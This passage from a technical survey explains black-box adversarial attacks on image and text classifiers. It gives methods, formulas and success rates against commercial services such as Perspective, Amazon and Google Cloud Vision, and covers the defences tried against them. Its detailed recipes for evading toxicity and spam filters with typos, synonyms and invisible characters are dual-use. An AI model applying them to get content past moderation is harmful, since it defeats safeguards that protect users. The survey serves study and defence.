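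After six rounds, the substitute that started from MNIST digits was 81.20% accurate and the one that started from hand-drawn digits was 67.00% accurate, compared with 94.97% for MetaMind's model. Yet MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second. A substitute can misclassify many digits and still produce examples that the target misclassifies, as long as its boundaries between classes are close enough to the target's. In a test on a local classifier of road signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, examples from substitutes with 71% accuracy.

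The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture, although it helps. Against a local digit classifier at ε = 0.4, examples made on a substitute with the same architecture succeeded 75.74% of the time, compared with 43.48% to 65.95% for examples from eight other architectures. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited. That seems to understate the difference at this ε, though the other architectures reached 72% to 80% at larger values of ε.

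### Queries and error rates at the three services

Doubling a set of 100 starting images six times gives 6,400 images, and doubling a set of 150 six times gives 9,600. To save queries, the researchers also tried a version that stopped doubling after three rounds and then added only 400 images per round, for a total of 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000. This version also reversed the direction of the step from time to time. All figures below use FGSM with ε = 0.3.

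| Service | Queries | Errors with a neural-network substitute | Errors with a logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, hand-drawn start | 6,400 | 78.72% | not tested |
| MetaMind, MNIST start | 9,600 | 84.24% | not tested |
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon, query-saving version | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
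| Google, query-saving version | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The attacker queries the target only to train the substitute, and can then alter any number of digits without further queries. For Amazon's model, 800 queries were enough to produce 10,000 altered digits, 9,619 of which the model misclassified. Amazon disclosed in its documentation that the model was a form of logistic regression, which explains why a logistic-regression substitute imitated it so well. The researchers never found out what kind of model Google had used.

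These rates are shares of all 10,000 test digits, so they include digits that the services would have misclassified anyway. The models from Amazon and Google had error rates of about 8% on unaltered digits, which is high for MNIST. Alterations with a budget of 0.3 are also plainly visible on a digit. The experiment shows that an outsider who sees only the labels a model returns can build a working attack, but these models were easy targets.

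The percentages describe models that the three companies' systems trained in 2016, so they don't show how a current product would perform. The services have changed since then. By 2018, Google's Prediction API had become the Cloud Machine Learning Engine, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

### Why hiding the gradient does not stop a substitute

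Masking the gradient, as in defensive distillation, does not stop this attack, because the attacker computes gradients on an undefended substitute. Papernot and colleagues tested this on distilled digit classifiers they had trained on their own computers. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these classifiers, but the altered images they made by running it on a substitute fooled the distilled models.

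They found something similar with adversarial training. A classifier trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 misclassified only 10.12% of the ε = 0.3 examples they made directly on it, but 38.54% of those they made on a substitute. The attack that used less knowledge of the classifier succeeded more often, which is one sign of a masked gradient. When they trained the classifier at ε = 0.3 instead, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. Training on changes as large as the attacker's therefore blocked the substitute attack, at least on MNIST.

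Substitutes are harder to use on photographs and when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge noted in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that nobody had yet shown that substitutes trained on synthetic inputs could work for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. An attacker can instead download networks already trained on ImageNet and prepare the attack without querying the target. Yanpei Liu and others did this against Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, but only 18% of their targeted examples transferred, according to Ilyas and colleagues.

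### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns a score with each label, the attacker can measure how the score responds to small changes in the picture. The simplest method, called finite differences, changes one pixel at a time:

∂P/∂xᵢ ≈ (P(x + h·eᵢ) − P(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

P is the probability the service reports for a class, h is a small change, and eᵢ selects pixel i. For the four-pixel cat from the first section, raising the first pixel by 0.01 changes the probability of "cat" from 0.5987 to 0.6035, and lowering it by 0.01 changes it to 0.5939. Dividing the difference between the two results by 0.02 gives a slope of about 0.48. The attacker has found one component of the gradient with two queries, without seeing any weights.

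Eight queries give the whole gradient for four pixels. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once, in random patterns:

g = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ (P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ))·uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ scales it down, and n is the number of patterns. For each pattern, the attacker compares the score of the picture with the scaled noise added to its score with the noise subtracted. The pattern is weighted by the difference between the two scores, and its direction is reversed if adding it lowers the score. The average over many patterns points roughly along the true gradient, which is good enough for PGD because each step can correct errors in the one before.

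They tested the method on a copy of Inception v3 running on their own computers, using only its outputs. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they tried to make the network assign a randomly chosen wrong class without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made service that labels photographs, listed only some of its classes for each image, did not publish the full set, and gave scores that did not behave like probabilities. An attacker can't follow the score of a class that isn't listed, so for such services the researchers started with an image that already had the target label on its list. To have a picture of skiers labelled "dog", the attacker starts with a photograph of a dog, then alternates between blending in some of the skiers and adjusting the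 pixels to bring the score for "dog" back up. The blending stops when the picture is within the allowed difference from the original photograph of the skiers.

When Inception v3 returned only its top label and that label's score, this method succeeded on 93.6% of the pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. The paper presents one successful attack on Cloud Vision itself, a picture in which the service labelled the skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. The budget was 0.1, twice as large as in the tests on Inception v3, and the paper does not give the number of queries. One picture is enough to show that the attack was possible on the live service, but not to estimate how often it would have worked.

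### Skipping the gradient

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reported a success rate against Cloud Vision. Its method, SimBA, never estimates a gradient. The attacker picks a random direction, such as one colour of one pixel or a faint wave across the whole picture, and takes a small step along it. If the score of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise the attacker tries the opposite step and, if that fails too, picks another direction. Each update took about 1.5 queries on average.

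The directions are all at right angles to each other, so T steps of length ε produce a perturbation whose L2 norm is at most √T·ε. Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this limit, so the attack can take many steps that each have a small effect on the classifier. On a local ResNet-50, SimBA changed the label of 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures after an average of 1,665 queries. The version that used waves averaged 1,283 queries and succeeded on 97.8%. These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts are not comparable with the 11,550 queries for an attack that aimed for a chosen class.

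Guo and colleagues counted an attack on Cloud Vision as successful if it removed the three highest-ranked labels from the service's list. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries each. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so an attempt cost at most $7.50. With 50 pictures, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Removing the top labels was an easier goal than getting a picture of skiers labeled as a dog. In the paper's main example, weapon labels replaced the camera labels at the top of the list, but "gun" and "weapon" had already appeared lower on the original list.

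### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, also used only the scores, but changed just one pixel. The L0 budget is therefore 1, and the L∞ budget is unlimited. A gradient helps little because it describes the effect of small changes, and this attack needs a large one. The successful attacks shifted each colour channel of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 158 levels out of 255.

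The search used differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses. Each guess consists of a position in the picture and a colour. The program combines existing guesses into new ones, gets the network's scores for the picture with each new guess applied, and keeps a new guess only if it does better than the old one it is paired with. On average, the search took between 12,400 and 25,600 evaluations of the network.

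| Images | Networks | Success rate of untargeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | three networks | 63.53% to 72.85% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | three networks | 22.60% to 35.20% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.04% |

The figures in the second row are more informative than the highest ones, which people often cite. The Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 contains pictures that someone had already blurred, rotated or corrupted with bad pixels, and the researchers included pictures that the networks misclassified before the attack. Trying random colours on random pixels succeeded on 15.57% to 49.70% of the Kaggle pictures. On the original test set, the researchers attacked only correctly classified pictures, and the attack failed on about two thirds or more of them. The ImageNet result comes from 150 pictures and an old network that classified only 57.26% of unaltered pictures correctly.

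Su and colleagues suggest that the attack weakens the case for the linear account, since changing one pixel can fool a classifier without many tiny changes adding up. But a single large change differs in kind from the faint ones that the linear account tries to explain. The attack also has little practical value against a hosted service. Su and colleagues altered pictures after resizing them for the network and avoided lossy compression. A service that shrinks an uploaded photograph would blend the altered pixel with its neighbours or drop it.

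### Working from the label alone

Many products show no scores. A small change to the picture usually leaves the answer the same, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. Brendel and colleagues solved this problem by starting with a picture that the target already misclassifies and moving it towards the original.

The Boundary Attack can start from random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the wrong class. The attacker takes a random step sideways, staying the same distance from the original picture, and then a small step towards it. If the classifier still gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps the new picture; otherwise, the attacker returns to the previous one. Near a smooth boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the program shortens them.

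On ResNet-50, the final perturbations were about as small as those of the best attacks with full access to the gradient. But the search needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Much of the search makes an already faint perturbation fainter. In a targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the image looked clearly like a cat to people, but the network classified it as a Dalmatian.

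Because such attacks keep the picture misclassified from the first query onwards, the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries is a more useful measure than the success rate. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities respectively, without using the scores that Clarifai returned. They found these models harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures contained slightly visible noise. The paper shows five examples for each model but gives no average number of queries.

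The Boundary Attack throws away every failed step, although a failure also shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. For a picture x on the boundary, they estimate the direction that leads further into the wrong class:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b)·u_b

Each u_b is one of B random directions, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the target gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the right one. The average adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts the others, so it points away from the boundary. This works like the estimate from scores, but uses only whether each label is wrong.

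HopSkipJump then repeatedly estimates the direction, jumps along it, and returns to the boundary by binary search. The search tries the blend halfway between the picture reached by the jump and the original, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten queries locate the crossing point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. A later comparison, *Back in Black* (2021), describes HopSkipJump as better than the Boundary Attack in both success rate and typical perturbation size.

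Recent work has further reduced the number of queries needed. One family of methods measures how far the original picture must move along a straight ray before its label changes. This turns yes-or-no answers into a distance, which the attacker tries to minimize by searching for a better ray. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients from substitute models to suggest promising rays, and reports better query efficiency than 11 earlier methods. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, so that the search continues partly in the direction of its previous moves, and reports beating 13. The two teams overlap heavily and both tested on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so their results are not independent confirmations.

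In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that several label-only attacks, which flip the signs of a pattern and check the label, in effect approximate the sign of the gradient, the same quantity that FGSM uses. They choose the starting pattern for their own attack without any queries. They tested the attack on commercial services and local models, and claim its advantage is clearest when the attacker can make only a few queries.

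### What each kind of answer is worth

The 2018 experiments on Inception v3 are the cleanest comparison, because Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same network with the same budget and changed only what it returned. When it returned only labels, they replaced the missing score with the share of many randomly noised copies of the image that still received the target label. The last two columns of the table convert their median query counts into cost and time, using Clarifai's price at the time of $2.40 per 1,000 queries and Google's limit of 1,800 queries per minute.

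| What the target returns | How the attacker uses it | Median queries per picture | Success rate, chosen class | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Estimates the gradient directly | 11,550 | 99.2% | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its score | Starts from the wrong class and keeps its score high | 49,624 | 93.6% | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | Measures how well the label survives noise | 2.7 million | 90% | $6,480 | 25 hours |
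| Nothing | Relies on transfer from public models | 0 | 18% | $0 | none |

The last row is the attack on Clarifai, which had a different target and budget, so only the first three rows are strictly comparable. The third row is based on 100 pictures instead of 1,000.

Hiding the scores is a weaker defence than this table suggests. The attack needed more than 200 times as many queries without them, but much of that increase came from the methods of 2018. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of untargeted attacks, the best label-only method needed 30,000 queries, a quarter of the figure for the Boundary Attack, and according to NIST's 2025 taxonomy, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. Hiding scores also does nothing against the substitute attack of 2016, which used only labels. It still denies attackers the easiest route, and a later section describes what happened to an email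 filter that disclosed its scores. But honest customers lose the scores too, and some of them need to know which answers are doubtful.

Rounding is a weaker version of the same defence. Suppose the service reports the cat's probability in whole percentages. If the attacker changes the first pixel by 0.001 in each direction, both answers are 60% and the slope seems to be zero. With changes of 0.05, the answers are 62% and 57%, which gives a slope of 0.5, close to the true 0.48. Rounding forces the attacker to take larger steps or average over more patterns, but the attacker can still estimate the slope. Brendel and colleagues point out that randomness in a model's behaviour also disrupts estimates from scores. An attacker can average that out too, by making more queries.

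Rate limits slow an attack on many pictures much more than an attack on one. Chen and colleagues cite Google's limit of 1,800 queries per minute as an obstacle to large-scale attacks, and it was one for label-only attacks in 2018. At the same rate, SimBA's 5,000 queries take less than three minutes. A limit low enough to prevent this attack would also stop any customer who wants to label a photo collection. Prices also fail to deter some attacks. Seven dollars is a lot to pay to get a spam picture past a filter once, but not if the attacker can reuse the picture thousands of times.

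### Watching for similar queries

A provider can also look for attacks in the queries a customer sends. Attacks guided by a model's scores or labels all submit hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture, which few ordinary customers do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this pattern with a stateful defence, which keeps a record of earlier queries. Most defences are stateless, meaning they examine each input on its own.

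The detector converts each picture into a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar pictures have similar lists, and stores the list with the customer's account. It compares each new picture's list with the nearest stored lists and raises an alarm if they are too close. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the detector needs a minimum number of stored queries before it can start. A larger minimum gives an attacker more queries before the first check.

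The argument for this approach is that it uses an advantage the provider of a hosted service has over an attacker. The provider sees the whole sequence of queries and can close the account, while the attacker sees only the answers. The approach also doesn't require a robust model, which nobody knows how to build for ordinary photographs.

The main difficulty with stateful detection is false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a security camera sending a still every few seconds produces a series of nearly identical pictures, as an attack does. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe a basic trade-off in which a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. They derive upper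 limits on the detection rate for a broad class of ways to compare pictures.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters when attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the other accounts. It flags 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. The provider could respond to an alarm with a delay or a closer look, but could hardly justify closing the account.

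Attackers can also adapt by spreading their queries across several accounts, which defeats a detector that looks at one account at a time, as Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016. Blacklight, a later system, reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and looks for matches. The 2026 paper on soft labels reports that known label-only attacks can get past it. The paper also describes a third kind of detector, which ignores similarity and looks for a series of pictures whose two most likely classes are almost tied. Security-camera stills would rarely trigger it, but an attacker whose pictures are that close to the boundary between classes has probably almost succeeded.

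A detector that monitors queries cannot catch an attack that involves no earlier queries. In later attacks on commercial vision-language models, for example, attackers prepared a picture entirely on public models and sent the target only the finished picture. The 2019 proposal therefore combines query monitoring with a separate defence against attacks that transfer from other models, and claims only that the combination might make a hosted model robust. One possible defence against transfer is to train the model on adversarial examples made on several other networks. According to Brendel and colleagues, this worked against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition, but those attackers could not query the target model.

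## Typos against toxicity and sentiment classifiers

Many text classifiers can be misled by typing mistakes that people read past easily. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, exploited this weakness in Perspective, a service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw had just launched. Perspective scored each comment for toxicity, meaning how likely a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable remark was to drive someone out of a discussion. Its developers had trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people.

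The researchers took nine insulting sample sentences from Perspective's demonstration site. They altered only the insulting words, by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or putting a dot or spaces between letters. Like the attackers of hosted image services, they could see Perspective's toxicity scores but not its model. The original sentences scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%, about the level of harmless remarks.

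Nine hand-picked sentences cannot show how often the trick would work. But an edit that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a list of altered words and reuse it. When the researchers added "not" to the original insults, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective's scores seemed to depend more on certain words than on the meaning of the sentence, which would explain both results.

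Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and is offering customers no help in moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so nobody can repeat the 2017 test on the 2017 model. Retraining could change the results substantially. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic in the same standard collection. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the service after a major update in 2022 and still found several kinds of toxic language that it handled badly.

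### Why FGSM does not carry over to text

FGSM needs inputs that can change by a small amount. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but a letter cannot become slightly more like another letter. A text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a point between two embeddings usually corresponds to no token.

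Suppose that "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3), that its nearest neighbour "fine" has (0.5, 0.4), and that an FGSM step of 0.1 lowers both of the numbers for "good". The result is (0.7, 0.2), which is not the embedding of any word. If the attacker rounds it to the nearest word, the result is "good" again. A step long enough to reach a different word may land closest to one with an unrelated meaning.

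*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of rounding on three local sentiment classifiers, which sort film reviews into positive and negative. FGSM followed by a search for the nearest word fooled them on 25% to 41% of reviews. The paper's own attack, which makes typos and word swaps directly, succeeded on 80% to 95%.

FGSM is still useful for training, because the perturbed embeddings do not have to correspond to words there. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a 2020 name-recognition system that perturbs its input in this way during training.

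### What a typo does to the input

A model that works with whole words has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every other word with a single "unknown" token. If "terrible" is in the vocabulary and "terribel" is not, the typo removes the most informative word in the review from the model's input. Perspective may have worked this way in 2017. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that it gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%, but they could not inspect the model to check.

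Other models split unfamiliar words into pieces. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, might keep "beautiful" as a single piece but split "beuatiful" into three or four pieces that appeared mostly in different words in its training data. Large language models also split text into pieces.

A third type of model builds each word's embedding from its characters, so no word is unknown. However, a misspelled word's embedding may be close to that of the wrong word. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) lists the words that one of these models placed closest to some misspellings. For "loral", a misspelling of "local", they included "moral" and "coral". For "taln", a misspelling of "talk", they included "tall" and "tale".

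### Estimating the effect of every letter change

HotFlip is a white-box attack that gets around the lack of small steps. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet, in which the entry for the actual character is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing symbol a with symbol b changes this vector by e_b − e_a, where e_a and e_b are the one-hot vectors of the two symbols. Putting this change into the straight-line approximation behind FGSM gives:

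change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a)·∇ₓJ = (gradient entry for b) − (gradient entry for a)

A character, unlike a pixel, has a finite list of possible replacements, and the attacker can estimate the effect of each with a single subtraction.

Suppose the alphabet has only four letters, d, n, p and t, and the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is (0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 1.0).

| Replacement | e_b − e_a | Estimated change in loss | Result |
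|---|---|---|---|
| d → n | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 | moon |
| d → p | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | moop |
| d → t | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | moot |

The change to "moot" has the highest estimate, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not allow changes that produced another real word, because these could alter the meaning. The attacker therefore chooses "moop".

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every replacement at every position. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, that is 13,800 candidates, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass. The scores are rough estimates, because a replacement changes two entries by a full unit and the loss is probably not linear over that distance. The attack therefore recomputes the gradient after each replacement, as PGD does after each step. It also keeps several of the most promising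 partly altered texts, in case the best first change doesn't lead to a successful attack. The number of replacements acts as an L0 budget.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level model that sorted news stories into four topics. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the model's label for a story about Soweto's centenary from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the model at least 90% confident in a wrong topic for more than 90% of the stories. The attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to make the model at least 50% confident in a wrong topic.

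Training on HotFlip's letter changes reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered stories. Training on perturbed embeddings reduced it only to 87.4%. Even the better method left the classifier poorly protected, which the researchers explain by noting that, to save time, they trained on a quicker version of the attack than the one they tested with. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks failed against longer ones for much the same reason.

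### Attacking commercial services with TextBugger

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can find the important words by deleting them one at a time:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score of the text without that word

Suppose a service is 90% sure that a review is negative. Without "dull" it is 40% sure, and without "film" it is 89% sure. The importance of "dull" is 0.50 and that of "film" is 0.01, so the attacker starts with "dull". Most black-box attacks on text follow roughly the same procedure as TextBugger:

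1. **Rank the words.** In long texts, TextBugger first scores whole sentences and starts with the ones that contribute most to the label.
2. **Try several small edits of the top word.** TextBugger inserts a space, deletes an inner letter, swaps two inner letters, replaces a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, or replaces the word with a related one.
3. **Keep the edit that lowers the score most.**
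4. **Compare the new text with the original.** TextBugger gives up if a separate model rates the similarity of the two texts below 0.8.
5. **Move on to the next word** until the label changes.

Li and colleagues ran this attack on ten sentiment services and models and five toxicity detectors. The sentiment figures below are for long film reviews. The last column gives the success rate after a commercial spelling checker corrected the altered texts.

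| Service | Task | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success after spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Sentiment | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | Sentiment | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| IBM Watson | Sentiment | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google Cloud NLP | Sentiment | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
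| ParallelDots | Toxicity | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Aylien | Toxicity | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 42.7% |

For Amazon's service, 1.2% of the words means two or three words in a typical review. The result for Perspective is better evidence than the nine sentences of 2017 because it comes from a large set of Wikipedia comments. It is also less dramatic, since about four in ten attempts failed. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problem in the next version, so the table describes the services as they were in 2018.

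The choice of which words to alter matters far more than the number of changes. Altering a random 10% of the words fooled the researchers' local sentiment classifiers less than 3% of the time, just as random noise rarely fools an image classifier.

An attacker can also prepare texts on a local model and send only the finished texts to the service, but this worked less well than querying the service. Texts made on local sentiment models fooled the commercial ones 14.5% to 39.5% of the time, and the best result against Perspective was 38.1%. Those rates may be enough for someone who posts many comments and expects some to fail.

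Spelling correction removed more than half of the attack's successes in five of the seven rows. This probably overstates how well the defence works, because the attacker had not prepared for a spelling checker. An attacker who expected one could rely on replacing whole words, a change the checker undid less than 10% of the time.

### One or two typos per sentence

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) allowed the attacker one or two character edits per sentence. The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. The first and last letters of each word had to stay in place, because psychologists had found that people can still read words whose inner letters are jumbled. The attacker could not edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters.

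For one edit, the researchers tried every permitted change until one of them flipped the label. For two, they kept the most damaging first edit and then tried every second one, so a more thorough search might have found more errors. A real service might block an account long before it had tried so many versions, so the figures are best read as something near the worst case. They are for film reviews with two possible labels:

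| Classifier | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT, which uses word pieces | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was the most accurate classifier on clean text, but after a single typo it did worse than the simple whole-word model. Models that use word pieces or characters can still use the undamaged part of a misspelled word, but Pruthi and colleagues explain that these models also give the attacker more options. A whole-word model turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown token, so the attacker has in effect one option. BERT can split each misspelling into a different set of pieces, and the attacker needs only one misspelling that works.

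Adversarial training barely helped. It raised BERT's accuracy to 47.0% under one edit but lowered it to 20.2% under two, because what the model learned about misspellings of some words did not carry over to others. Li and colleagues had reported better results, with retrained models misclassifying only 11% to 28% of adversarial texts. But they counted errors on a collection of such texts, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for new edits against the retrained model, which is a harder test and closer to what an attacker would do.

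A separate word recogniser placed in front of the classifier worked much better. This small network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this representation. The researchers trained the network on film reviews they had filled with random typos.

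The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and its designers compared three ways of handling any other word: passing it on unchanged, using a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replacing it with a neutral word such as "a".

| Defence in front of BERT | No edits | One edit | Two edits | Words it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – |
| After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% |
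| Recogniser, passing unknown words on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Recogniser with a larger second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| Recogniser, using a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% |

With a neutral word, the defence recovered 29 of the 44 points lost to one edit and 43 of the 66 lost to two, but lost two points on clean text. It did slightly better than the second recogniser, even though that recogniser got far fewer words wrong. The researchers attribute this to sensitivity, the share of misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs. Of 100 misspellings of a word, about 30 produced distinct inputs when the recogniser passed unknown words on, 15 with the second recogniser and 11 with the neutral word. A defence against typos therefore has to limit the number of distinct inputs an attacker can produce as well as correct most mistakes.

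The neutral word did more harm in another task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 89% to 84% because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names. The recogniser had also trained on the same four kinds of typo that the attacker used, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle inserted spaces or look-alike symbols.

### Changes that a spelling checker misses

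If an attack replaces words with other correctly spelled words, a spell checker has nothing to correct. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes one such attack, TextFooler. Like TextBugger, it ranks words by the effect of deleting them. It then looks for up to 50 near-synonyms of each important word and discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a similarity model. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing about 6% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review.

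Other attacks change the characters in ways that a reader cannot see. A computer stores the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as different symbols, although they look alike. Some symbols have no width, and others make the computer reverse or delete text. Boucher and others used such symbols in 2021 to fool text classifiers. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) reuses their method against fact-checking systems and explains that the altered words turn into unknown tokens or the wrong pieces, as they would with a typo. The attack needs only black-box access, and its budget is the number of symbols changed.

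*Fall of Giants* (2021) tested zero-width symbols on commercial text services and notes that criminals had already hidden them in phishing links by 2018. A service can strip most invisible symbols before the classifier runs, but it has to do so carefully because some emoji and scripts need them. Look-alike letters are harder to filter because a Cyrillic letter is normal in a Russian comment.

### Does the altered text still mean the same?

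An attack on text counts only if people still understand the original message. For images, researchers can limit the norm of the perturbation, but *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that text has no equally good proxy for what a person notices. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes only one word, but it reverses the meaning, so the classifier should change its answer.

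The usual check is to have people label the altered texts. Typos do well on it:

- Pruthi and colleagues found that 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment, against 49 of 50 unaltered ones.
- In the HotFlip study, the median accuracy of people sorting news stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.
- Li and colleagues collected 3,177 judgements from 297 people, who gave the original label to 94.9% of altered texts and 95.5% of unaltered ones. The participants spotted only about 30% of the changes.

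Synonym attacks look much weaker under the same scrutiny. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that people found its altered texts similar to the originals. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that this test was too easy, because sentences that differ by a word or two can look similar even when they mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 meaning "agree". The 2018 attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. One successful TextFooler attack changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one.

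They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people did agree, and added a grammar checker. These are the results against BERT:

| Texts | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

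Most of the original success came from replacements that were not really synonyms. When Morris and colleagues removed only the filter on how close the two words had to be, success on these texts rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker changed it by about one point. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the same limit in 2017, when they adapted HotFlip to whole words with strict rules about meaning and found valid examples for only 2% of the sentences. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks it evaluated fooled the classifier, but often with unnatural language that no longer fitted the original label.

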